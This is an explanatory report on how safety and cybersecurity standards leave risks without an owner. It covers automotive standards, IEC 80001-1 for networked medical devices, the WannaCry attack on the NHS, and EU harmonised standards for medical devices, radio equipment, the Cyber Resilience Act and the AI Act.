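The scope of ISO 26262 excluded failures without a fault, but the mandate of the committee that prepared it was wide enough to cover them. Subcommittee 32 of ISO's road vehicle committee deals with "Electrical and electronic components and general system aspects", and it prepared ISO 26262, both versions of 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. It did not have to persuade another standards body to give up a protocol, as happened between ITU-T and the IETF, or wait for another body to finish its part.

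Carmakers also had more reason to close the gap than the operators that leased out SS7 addresses. A carmaker that sells a car with a dangerous blind spot may have to pay for the crashes, whereas those operators mostly put other operators' customers at risk. Carmakers also buy most of their electronics, so they can write a standard into their suppliers' contracts. The companion standard left ISO 26262 in place, so no company had to abandon work it had already paid for.

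The 2022 standard also reduces the danger that people will wrongly assume another standard covers a hazard. A table in its introduction assigns each source of hazard to one or more standards. For example, attacks through security weaknesses fall under ISO/SAE 21434, and eye damage from a lidar's laser falls under IEC 60825. Some rows are less clear, such as the one for hazards from roadside equipment and communication between vehicles, which lists four standards or series without ranking them. The standard does not treat an owner's deliberate changes to a system as foreseeable misuse.

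The committee's success was limited to vehicles that companies sell. UL covered driverless vehicles two years before ISO did. Prototypes on public roads needed a public authority to oversee them. Pennsylvania published testing guidance in July 2018, and its officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, but when the NTSB reported in November 2019, other companies could still test there under the rules that had applied to Uber.

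## Medical devices on hospital networks

The subcommittee behind ISO 26262 could cover the missing risk by extending its own work, but in hospitals the risk came from connecting medical equipment to computer networks, which different committees handle. Those committees formed a joint group, which in 2010 published a standard that assigns the risk an owner. The available surveys and case studies found few hospitals using it.

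### Where each standard stops

Manufacturers of medical devices follow standards that regulators recognize. *Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices* describes ISO 14971 as a process for manufacturers to identify, evaluate and control the hazards of their products. IEC 62304 covers the development of device software and, according to *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices*, also requires manufacturers to manage risk under ISO 14971. Hospital IT departments work from other standards, chiefly ISO/IEC 27001, whose subjects include security policy, access control and incident response (*From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms*, 2026).

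Patient monitors used to run on a closed network that their manufacturer supplied and maintained. When hospitals moved them onto the general network, the manufacturer lost control over what else ran there, and nobody had tested the monitors as part of the new system. A general safety standard for medical equipment required manufacturers to supply some information about network connections. But IEC's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2010) states that no earlier standard had addressed how to connect devices without compromising care. The risk came from combining the devices with the network, and combining AI agents from different companies in a chain can create risk in the same way.

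*Risikomanagement für medizinische Netzwerke in der Intensiv- und Notfallmedizin* (Ahlbrandt, Röhrig and colleagues, 2013), a position paper by German medical and engineering societies, describes real failures on hospital networks. One ventilator switched itself off without an alarm some time after staff had connected it to the intensive care unit's data system. The data system kept requesting readings, and the ventilator started a new process for each request without freeing the memory used by the last. Eventually it overwrote memory that it needed to run. In another unit, a program that displayed infusion pump alarms remotely lost several of them, and nurses who relied on it reacted late.

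### A scanner that needs a patch

Suppose a hospital has an MRI scanner whose control computer runs Windows. The scanner is on the shared network so that doctors elsewhere in the building can see the images. Microsoft publishes an urgent security patch because a worm, a program that spreads by itself, is exploiting a weakness in Windows.

A hospital's IT department can patch office computers within days, but it usually may not patch a scanner. Ahlbrandt and colleagues explain that users may change a device's software only within limits set by the manufacturer, which usually rule out operating system updates, firewalls and antivirus software. This restriction protects patients, since an untested patch could make the scanner malfunction, but it also leaves the scanner vulnerable until the manufacturer has tested the patch. In one of the German cases, a worm got in while technicians were servicing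 an image archive and infected the central stations of the patient monitors.

The hospital could disconnect the scanner in the meantime, but then the images would no longer reach the doctors.

| Party | What it can do | Where its part stops |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Test the patch and approve it for the scanner | Does not control the hospital's network and may have no deadline |
| IT department | Patch other computers and block traffic to the scanner | May not change the scanner's software and may not know what a disconnection would do to patients |
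| Clinical engineers | Maintain the scanner and call in the manufacturer | Do not run the network |
| Radiology staff | Carry on without the network for a while | Can neither patch the scanner nor secure the network |

Each party can do its part correctly while the scanner stays connected and unpatched. German law made hospitals responsible for operating devices safely, and Ahlbrandt and colleagues argue that a hospital that connects a device takes on responsibility for the whole system, much as a manufacturer would. So in Germany the risk had a legal owner, but hospitals had no agreed method for managing it.

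### A joint group names an owner

After several serious failures of networked devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, met with hospitals, clinical engineers and manufacturers in 2005. *Risk Management Process for Physiological Monitors on a Medical IT Network* (Fitzgerald, 2017) traces the standard IEC 80001-1 to that meeting. ISO and IEC then set up a joint working group from an IEC subcommittee on electrical equipment in medical practice and ISO's committee on health informatics, so neither committee had to give up its subject. In the final ISO vote, 17 of the 18 active members that voted were in favour, and IEC published the standard in October 2010.

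The standard applies to any network with at least one medical device on it, and it divides the work as follows:

- The responsible organization, usually the hospital, has overall responsibility for the network.
- Its top management sets the policy, provides the staff and appoints a risk manager, who may be an outside contractor.
- The risk manager brings together clinicians, engineers, IT staff and manufacturers, and decides whether and on what terms a device may be connected.
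- Manufacturers supply technical information, including what could go wrong if the network fails.
- Written responsibility agreements can record who does what over the life of the network.

In the scanner example, an agreement might give the manufacturer ten days to test an urgent patch. The risk manager would decide in advance who disconnects the scanner if testing takes longer, and how the images would then reach the doctors.

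The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk or address legal requirements. It does not apply if one manufacturer supplies the complete system, including the network, because that manufacturer is then responsible. It also excludes devices that patients buy and use without a healthcare provider's supervision, so a patient who connects such a glucose monitor to home Wi-Fi has to manage the risk without the standard.

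The joint group worked as a remedy for divided mandates. The problem fell within its remit, and it finished its project about five years after the FDA's meeting and assigned each task to someone. But it could not make hospitals accept those tasks.

### Why hospitals did not use it

Fitzgerald surveyed IT and clinical engineering managers in Irish hospitals in April and May 2017. Of the 90 people approached, 27% replied, so the figures are based on about 24 answers. While 96% had medical devices on their networks, only 5% were very aware of the standard and 32% had never heard of it. None had assessed their network against it, although Fitzgerald cites one large Dublin teaching hospital that had done so a few years earlier.

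Respondents said the main obstacles were lack of knowledge, unclear roles and responsibilities, and network governance. The standard is meant to settle the last two, but a hospital has to settle them, at least provisionally, before anyone can take charge of introducing the standard. One respondent described a "Them and US" relationship between clinical engineers and IT staff, who constantly debated which cable marked the boundary between them.

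The working group also collected feedback from a US healthcare provider, an Austrian cancer unit and an Australian health service that had tried to apply the standard. MacMahon, Cooper and McCaffery (2018), in *Revising IEC 80001-1*, report three barriers: top managers saw no return on the investment, IT and biomedical engineering departments did not understand each other's work, and staff found the standard too complicated. Hospitals that had already suffered a virus or lost patient records were more willing to apply it. IEC and ISO published eight technical reports between 2012 and 2016 to help, but hospitals often did not know about them or found them insufficient.

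Experience may also explain part of the difference. *Pathways, technology and the patient* points out that device manufacturers are used to applying standards of this type, whereas hospitals have struggled with them. AAMI, an American association for medical technology, tried to win over senior executives with a paper, *Health IT Risk Management*, that opens by explaining why they should pay attention to these risks.

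The same joint group produced the second edition, IEC's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2021). It extends the standard to health software and follows the structure of ISO 31000, a general risk management standard that IT departments are more likely to know. In *IT risk management for medical devices in hospital IT networks*, Richter and Ammenwerth (2023) judge that the new edition gives more concrete advice but is still hard to apply. They add that many German-speaking hospitals were still using a translation of the 2010 edition.

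To make the task easier, Richter and Ammenwerth compiled 49 measures with the help of 22 experts and tried them in a 325-bed Austrian hospital that had 17 medical devices on its network and had not yet introduced the standard's risk management. In three months, the staff put 38 of the measures into practice and rated most of them as simple, which suggests that the difficulty lay partly in how the standard was written. However, 17 devices is a small number. *Analyzing medical device connectivity and its effect on cyber security* found that German university hospitals had about 25,000 medical devices on average, though only a small share were networked.

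A hospital manager would have had good reason to doubt the standard, because nobody knows how well it works against current cyberattacks. According to Richter and Ammenwerth, it contains no method for measuring its effect. The best evidence in its favour comes from small trials. Fitzgerald cites a German test of a chain of intensive care devices that found and dealt with eleven risks, and a Canadian long-term care unit that reported substantial savings. Both trials involved people who wanted to use the standard.

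IEC 80001-1 addresses its main instruction to hospital managers, but the standard is voluntary, so they could decline the responsibility by doing nothing. Following it was also unlikely to attract patients, who do not choose hospitals by their network risk files. Some managers worried that accepting the role would bring liability. Ahlbrandt and colleagues reported in 2013 that the standard had left many German hospitals unsure of their legal position.

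### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry locked computers and demanded a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries and hit the National Health Service (NHS) in England hard, although the attackers had not specifically targeted it. The main account is the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which the office corrected in April 2018. Older articles, such as one by Digital Health, use the slightly higher figures from the first version.

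| Effect in England | Number |
|---|---|
| Trusts (bodies that run hospitals and other services) affected | At least 80 of 236 |
| – infected and locked out of devices | 34 |
| – not infected but disrupted | 46 |
| General practices infected | 595 |
| Appointments cancelled | 6,912 identified, about 19,000 estimated |
| Trusts that diverted emergency patients | 5 |
| Pieces of diagnostic equipment infected | 1,220, or 1% of the total |

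NHS organizations reported no harm to patients. The equipment figure leaves out devices that trusts disconnected as a precaution, though the disruption was similar whether a scanner was infected or disconnected. Some hospitals could not send MRI results to clinicians in other parts of the building.

The scanners' situation was much like the example above. Some ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching. Vendors managed these machines and trusts could not update them. National NHS bodies told the auditors that vendor support was often poor. Even a prompt vendor could not have obtained a regular patch before the attack, because Microsoft released one for XP only afterwards. Trusts could have protected the scanners by isolating them from the rest of the network, though this would have meant manual work. IEC 80001-1 would have helped, because it requires a hospital to document its connected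 devices and plan for such events.

Most of the damage, however, occurred because many trusts had not patched their ordinary computers. Most infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had patched in March. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, had told trusts to install the patch. The responsible organization, the remedy and the instruction were therefore all clear for these computers. Trusts could also have protected themselves by managing their internet firewalls better.

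The WannaCry attack on the NHS is stronger evidence of weak enforcement than of gaps between standards. Local trusts were responsible for their own security, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had followed its advice. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them fix the problems.

### Regulators turn to manufacturers

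After the attack, the NHS relied on management instructions. The Department told local bodies to stop using unsupported software or actively manage it by April 2018. National bodies asked every trust's board to make sure it had implemented all 39 security alerts from the spring of 2017.

Regulators elsewhere concentrated on manufacturers, whom they already supervised. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) describes the FDA's 2023 guidance, which covers manufacturers' duties before and after a device goes on sale. Under the guidance, manufacturers should have a process for handling vulnerabilities and provide a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a device's software. With this list, a hospital can see whether a newly discovered weakness affects its scanner without waiting for the manufacturer. A US law passed in December 2022 had already required both the list and the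 process for new connected devices.

*Supporting Cybersecurity Risk Management for Medical Devices via the SECUMAN Ontology* (2026) lists cybersecurity guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and a 2020 document from an international forum of regulators. Standards for manufacturers followed, including IEC 81001-5-1 in 2021 and the American standard SW96 in 2023. These rules should bring faster patches for newer devices, but someone still has to install the patches, and hospitals keep expensive scanners for many years.

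Hospitals faced fewer binding requirements. The US standards agency NIST published a voluntary model design for securing wireless infusion pumps. In Switzerland, however, Article 74 of the Medical Devices Ordinance, reproduced in Lawbrary's *Cyber security* (2023), requires healthcare institutions to protect networked devices against electronic attack. Hospitals must also evaluate and document their measures within a risk management system that forms part of their quality management. Much of what IEC 80001-1 only recommends is therefore mandatory for Swiss hospitals.

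Enforcement is still limited. The Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, inspected 25 of about 280 hospitals in 2023 (Swissmedic, 2024). At that rate, it would inspect each hospital about once every eleven years. It found shortcomings in every area it inspected, particularly in quality management. In slides for a Swiss medical technology event in June 2023, Waespe (2023) reported that over 60% of the medical devices examined had at least one security problem, such as outdated firmware or suspicious internet connections.

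In August 2026, *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts blamed regulatory failures, tight funding and industry consolidation for serious hacking risks in healthcare. Two months earlier, the equipment maker Siemens Healthineers had announced a US government contract to develop software that helps hospitals decide what to patch and when. The announcement, reproduced in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026), puts the average time to apply a critical security update to hospital equipment at 491 days. The company benefits if the problem looks large, but even a quarter of that time would be too slow for an attack like WannaCry, which came about two months after Microsoft's patch. The announcement attributes the delay to understaffed security teams and to clinical staff who fear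 that updates will disrupt their work.

Hospitals still rely on isolation to protect equipment that nobody can update, and the same measure could have protected the XP scanners in 2017. *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026), an interview with the security researcher Davy Preuveneers, recommends this approach in its title.

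## Two EU product laws whose standards covered only part of the requirements

Hospitals could ignore IEC 80001-1 because they didn't have to use it and would have gained little from it. EU product law gives manufacturers a stronger reason to follow certain standards, because a product that complies with them is easier to sell throughout the EU. This works well only if the standards cover what the law requires. For medical devices and radio equipment, they covered only part of it, and official documents list what was missing.

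### How a standard acquires legal force

Since 1985 the EU has kept most technical detail out of many of its product laws. These laws set broad aims, called essential requirements, and standards from CEN, CENELEC or ETSI describe how to meet them. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The law states the essential requirements. The EU's former medical device directive, for example, told manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without explaining how.
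2. The European Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the products and requirements the standards should cover.
3. A committee drafts the standard or takes over an ISO or IEC text, and the national members vote on it. An annex, usually labelled with a Z, shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.
4. The Commission assesses whether the text fulfils the request.
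5. If it is satisfied, the Commission cites the standard by publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal, sometimes with restrictions.
6. From that day, authorities must presume that a product that follows the standard meets the requirements covered by the cited parts. This is the presumption of conformity.

The request limits what a committee can achieve. A 1998 request for standards on crushed rock and similar materials required CEN to submit a work programme within three months, report every year, and send its final drafts to the Commission for confirmation. To cover a property the request had left out, the committee had to submit a proposal to the Commission. Standards for products outside the request could not become harmonised standards. A committee that notices a missing risk can therefore write about it, but the text has no legal effect without the Commission's agreement.

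The assessment step relies partly on outside consultants. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardization, wants a permanent team within the Commission to replace them, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. ANEC also wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking standards against EU law.

A legal requirement that the standard does not cover still binds the manufacturer. The manufacturer loses only the presumption of conformity for that requirement and has to prove compliance in another way, such as with its own tests and documents. For some products it must also go to a notified body, an organization that a member state has authorized to check products against EU law. Each manufacturer and notified body then has to work out a method that the standard was supposed to provide.

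### Private texts that form part of EU law

*James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016) concerned crushed rock that Irish Asphalt supplied to go under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. After James Elliott finished the building, cracks in the floors and ceilings made it unusable, and repairs cost €1.5 million. An Irish court found that the rock contained pyrite, a mineral rich in sulphur, and did not meet the Irish version of the harmonised standard EN 13242.

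Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether EU judges could interpret a text written by a private organization. The Court held that they could, mainly because nobody can tell whether a product benefits from the presumption of conformity without consulting the standard. It also reasoned that the Commission initiates and monitors the drafting, and that the standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. A cited harmonised standard therefore "forms part of EU law", even though manufacturers may prove compliance by other means.

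The judgment also limits what governments can do about gaps. The Court recalled a 2014 ruling against Germany, which had imposed extra requirements on construction products that harmonised standards already covered. Under the construction law of the time, a government that believed a standard had missed a danger could not add its own condition for sale and had to raise the matter at European level.

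Buyers had more freedom than governments. The Court reasoned that the directive dealt with access to the market, not with what a seller owes a customer. The Irish courts could therefore use evidence other than the tests named in the standard, and the presumption did not require them to treat the rock as fit for its purpose under Irish sales law. The ruling gives manufacturers a reason to look beyond the standard, but buyers can use it only after something has gone wrong.

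If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them, but standards bodies earn money by selling copies. The non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the Commission for several harmonised standards, and the Commission refused to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the non-profits because it found an overriding public interest in disclosure (FRA's *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* (2024)). Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, calls the decision a landmark.

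The ruling may have made one kind of gap more likely. Many European standards reproduce ISO or IEC texts, whose owners do not want to release them for free. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), reports that copyright restrictions have kept international standards from reaching the Commission. The Commission cannot assess or cite a text it has not received, so manufacturers who follow that text get no presumption of conformity, however good it is.

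### How much risk a medical device may carry

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical device manufacturers, is one of these international texts. CEN adopted the 2007 version for Europe in 2009, with annexes claiming a presumption of conformity with the EU's medical device directives. In 2011 the Commission raised a concern about those annexes, and CEN decided to publish a new edition, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO 14971:2012*. Only the foreword and the annexes changed.

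In the new annexes to *EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012), CEN explains that an international standard does not aim to match European law exactly, and that following it alone does not fully satisfy any of the essential requirements. For the main directive, the table of correspondences marks only one requirement as covered, with reservations. CEN also lists seven "content deviations", points where the standard falls short of the law or might appear to.

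Several of these concern who decides that a risk is small enough. ISO 14971 let manufacturers set their own threshold for acceptable risk and disregard negligible risks. The directive required them to reduce every risk as far as possible and weigh all the remaining risks together against the device's benefit. The standard also counted safety information for users as a way of controlling risk, but CEN concluded that under the directive a warning label could not count as reducing the risk.

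The third deviation concerns an annex to ISO 14971 that describes reducing risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which allows a manufacturer to consider cost. Suppose a company makes an infusion pump that fails to detect an air bubble in the tube about once in 100,000 uses. A second sensor would reduce this to once in a million but add €60 to the price of each pump.

- Under ALARP, the company could leave the sensor out if it judged the cost to be out of proportion to the benefit.
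- Under the directive, it had to reduce the risk as far as possible, and CEN's annex states that this leaves no room for economic considerations. If cost was the only objection, the company had to add the sensor.
- The notified body examining the pump could not accept the cost argument either.

A company could therefore follow ISO 14971 correctly, document its decision and still break the law.

The strict rule has its own problem, because a third sensor would reduce the risk a little further, and so would a fourth. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group (2017) warned that a strict interpretation did not indicate where to stop and might keep safe and affordable devices from patients, and it offered manufacturers and notified bodies a common reading of "as far as possible". Notified bodies, the organizations that check devices, had to interpret the law themselves because neither the directive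 nor the standard specified a stopping point. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation later provided one by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk.

CEN could have rewritten the clauses for Europe, but manufacturers that sell worldwide would then have had to follow two versions of the same standard. ISO's committee writes for countries with many different laws and had no duty to copy one of them. By listing the deviations in annexes, CEN left the international text intact and told manufacturers where it fell short of EU law. But a company that had a certificate for ISO 14971 and hadn't read the annexes might easily have assumed that it had done everything the law required.

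CEN initially adopted the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 without the legal annexes. According to BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*, a later amendment added annexes for the new EU regulations without changing the technical content. BSI also notes that the coverage claimed in the 2012 edition was not particularly strong.

### Late standards for radio equipment

The EU's Radio Equipment Directive covers products that send or receive radio signals, from phones to toys with Wi-Fi. Since 2014 it has included three requirements related to cybersecurity. Equipment must not harm networks, must protect personal data and privacy, and must have features that protect against fraud. These requirements could not take effect until the Commission specified which kinds of equipment they covered (Reed Smith's *RED EU cybersecurity obligations for IoT products from August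 2025*). It did so in October 2021, about seven and a half years after the directive was adopted, and set 1 August 2024 as the start date.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on 5 August 2022 (European Commission, 2023). The two bodies had less than 24 months to write them and get them through the assessment, and by July 2023 the Commission had decided to move the start date. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) made the change. *The European Commission publishes EU 2023/2444 to postpone the EU cyber security*, by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute for telecommunications, explains that this gave CEN and CENELEC more time.

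| Date | Event | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Commission specifies the equipment covered | 9 before |
| 5 August 2022 | Commission requests standards | 0 |
| 20 July 2023 | Commission adopts the postponement | 11 |
| 1 August 2024 | Original start date | 24 |
| 30 January 2025 | Citation takes effect | 30 |
| 1 August 2025 | New start date | 36 |

Without the postponement, the requirements would have applied for six months before any standard could give a presumption of conformity. During that time, manufacturers would have needed a notified body to examine every type of equipment covered. The postponement avoided this, but it let companies sell new devices for another 12 months without meeting the cybersecurity requirements. The risk had an owner throughout, since the Commission had the legal power and CEN and CENELEC had a staffed project. The delay came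 from making the law depend on standards that did not yet exist.

### What the Commission refused to accept

The three EN 18031 standards each support one of the legal requirements. Part 1 covers internet-connected equipment in general. Part 2 covers equipment that processes personal data, including toys, childcare products and wearable devices. Part 3 covers equipment that handles money or virtual currency. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) cites all three, with restrictions.

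| Parts | Clauses | What the Commission objected to | When there is no presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" | They contain explanations and examples instead of specifications | Always, for these sections |
| All | 6.2.5.1 and 6.2.5.2, on default passwords | A manufacturer may let users go without a password | If users may do so |
| 2 | 6.1.3 to 6.1.6, on access to toys and childcare equipment | Some of the permitted methods may not work with parental control | If parents or guardians cannot control access |
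| 3 | 6.3.2.4, on secure updates | The criteria list several methods, none of which is enough by itself to protect financial assets | Always, for these criteria |

The password clauses show how a committee and a regulator can reach different answers about the same risk. There is a case for letting adults decide whether to protect their own devices, but one of the legal requirements protects networks. An attacker who takes over a camera without a password can use it against other people, even if the owner accepted the risk.

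To sell a product after 1 August 2025, a manufacturer had to work out which parts of the standard applied, then check its design against those parts and the restrictions. If the product satisfied both, the manufacturer could declare conformity itself. Otherwise, it needed a type-examination certificate from a notified body, according to CAICT's *The European Commission has incorporated EN 18031 into the harmonized standard*. In a type examination, the notified body assesses the product's design.

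The maker of an internet-connected baby camera can declare conformity and start selling if the camera requires a password, gives parents control over who can watch, and meets the other clauses that apply. If the app has a "skip" button on the password screen, the maker must remove the button or go to a notified body. A company that makes card readers must show a notified body that its updates are secure, because meeting the update criteria in part 3 gives no presumption of conformity, whichever method the company chooses.

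The restrictions showed manufacturers where the standard was insufficient and, for passwords and parental control, made the remedy fairly clear. For updates, the Commission explained that no single listed method was enough but did not specify a combination that would be, so two notified bodies could reasonably demand different measures. The Commission later published *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*.

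EN 18031 also leaves part of the kettle problem open. A kettle that its owner controls by phone is internet-connected radio equipment, so part 1 applies, and a compulsory password would make it harder for a stranger to switch it on. But part 1 supports the directive's requirement to protect networks, while a fire falls under the separate requirement on health and safety, for which EN 18031 gives no presumption of conformity. A kettle maker could therefore follow all of part 1 and still have to show that no remote command can start a fire.

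The radio rules will also apply only briefly. In 2026 the European Commission repealed them with effect from 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, a broader law on connected products and software, applies in full. The repeal prevents two sets of cybersecurity requirements from applying to the same device. Authorities can still check equipment that companies put on the market between 1 August 2025 and 10 December 2027. The radio rules will thus apply to new products for about 28 months, slightly less than the 30 months between the request for standards and the citation of one.

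### The first Cyber Resilience Act standard

The Cyber Resilience Act uses the same procedure on a larger scale. The European Commission requested standards from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in February 2025, and the first appeared 21 months later, on 18 November 2026. The Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* also reports that over 30 more are in preparation. Its *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* had scheduled the first standard for the third quarter of 2026, so it was one to two months late.

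The new standard, EN 40000-1-2, gives general principles for managing cybersecurity from a product's design to the end of support, and a companion, EN 40000-1-1, defines the terms. IBF Solutions (2026), a company that sells compliance software, reported that CEN-CENELEC had formally approved both in early October. Later standards will set detailed requirements for products such as browsers, routers and connected door locks. As the Commission describes it, EN 40000-1-2 resembles ISO 14971, because both describe a process for managing risk but don't specify how safe a particular product must be.

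The Commission announced the standard's publication but did not mention a citation in the Official Journal. Companies can work from the published standard, but they get no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. The Commission could cite it with restrictions, as it did with EN 18031. Manufacturers of some products that the act classes as important, including browsers and password managers, will need an outside assessment if they cannot rely on cited standards.

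The act applies in full 34 months after the request, compared with 24 months in the original timetable for radio equipment. If the remaining standards took 30 months from request to citation, as EN 18031 did, manufacturers would have them in August 2027, about four months before they needed them. That estimate is optimistic because EN 18031 had three parts and the new request covers more than ten times as many standards.

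On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardization to speed up the whole system (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an analysis for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems that led to the proposal.

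Under the proposal, the Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, and manufacturers could use interim texts to support their claims of conformity while a committee finished the full standard. Other standards organizations could contribute to urgent or highly specialized work. The proposal would also make harmonised standards free to read and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, which are technical requirements it adopts itself if no suitable standard exists. Kommerskollegium warned before the proposal that common specifications could also run into the copyright problem, because they could either leave out international standards or copy them without payment.

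The Commission estimates that these measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal. An average of 48 months would still be longer than the 34 months that the Cyber Resilience Act allows between the request for standards and the Act's full application. The interim texts may therefore matter more than faster development, provided that the Commission checks them as carefully as it checked EN 18031.

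## The AI Act's harmonised standards

Like the EU's radio and medical device laws, the AI Act sets broad requirements and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. But the Act protects fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, as well as health and safety, so its standards must cover subjects that product engineers rarely deal with. Its main technical requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts.

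The company that develops a system (the "provider" in the Act) must show that the system meets the requirements. For example, a company that sells a program for ranking job applicants by their CVs has to manage the risks to applicants, choose suitable training data, keep logs and let a person overrule the ranking. The Act does not specify how to measure whether the program treats older applicants unfairly, or how often it may misread a CV.

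### Ten subjects for one committee

The European Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for standards, M/593, in May 2023, about a year before the EU adopted the Act. It set a deadline of April 2025. The early start gave their joint committee, JTC 21, more time, but its experts had to draft standards for a law that was still under negotiation. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with an amended version, M/613, which supports the final Act and covers only high-risk systems.

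The European Commission's public guidance lists ten subjects for these standards. For each subject, the table gives an article of the Act and JTC 21's main text. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Article | Main text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1, prEN ISO/IEC 24970 |
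| Information for users | 13 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no subject of its own.

In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

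The right level of detail is hard to set for standards that cover every kind of high-risk system. A clause that requires providers to test accuracy "appropriately" only repeats the law. A 5% limit on errors might suit the CV program but would be far too lax for AI that stops a lift. The Commission's checklist also requires tests that others can reproduce and clauses that leave no room for arbitrary choices. A committee can meet these conditions by specifying how providers must choose and justify a limit, but two providers of similar programs may then choose different limits.

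### A shorter route for late drafts

JTC 21 missed the 2025 deadline. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise their committees, adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out two changes:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them for information and final comments.
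- If the public enquiry, in which national members vote and anyone interested can comment, had a positive result, CEN and CENELEC would skip the second national vote. The committee would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

The second change has the more serious consequences. Suppose a trade union points out during the enquiry that a draft's test for bias cannot detect discrimination against older applicants. Normally, the committee could correct the test before the final vote. Under the shortcut, the correction has to wait for the next version, and providers can follow the published one in the meantime. If the Commission cites that version, providers that follow it gain a presumption of conformity despite the flawed test.

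The first change mostly shifts influence away from experts in the working groups, who can still object to a finished draft but have less say over what goes into it. An organization that can afford to send only one person to occasional meetings loses more influence than a company with several full-time specialists.

CEN-CENELEC defended the package as a temporary balance between timely delivery and inclusiveness, reached after it consulted the Commission's officially recognized stakeholder organizations. Its strongest argument is that the enquiry remains open to everyone. The Commission can also refuse to cite a weak text or cite it with restrictions, as it did for radio equipment. The first standard apparently did not need the shortcut, since the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026.

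### Moving the legal deadline

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. The rules will now apply to systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. They will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

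The regulation gives two reasons, the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Without cited standards, makers of radio equipment would have needed notified bodies. But the AI Act lets most providers of high-risk AI in sensitive areas assess their own systems, and among these areas it involves notified bodies only for biometric systems. In August 2026, the CV program's provider would have had to assess the program without an agreed method, and the authorities of the 27 member states could later each have disagreed with that assessment in a different way.

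The delay also enlarges an existing exemption. A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a system before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could launch its CV program in November 2027 and sell it for years. Frequent software updates might eventually end the exemption, which gives the provider a reason to describe each change as minor.

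For machinery, the legislators tried to prevent a gap between two laws. They moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Until standards for those rules exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's cited standards to show that they comply. Few of the earlier cases had a planned interim arrangement like this.

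### What the first cited standard covers

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the standards to take legal effect. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It took legal effect nearly 41 months after the first request, compared with 30 months for the radio equipment standards.

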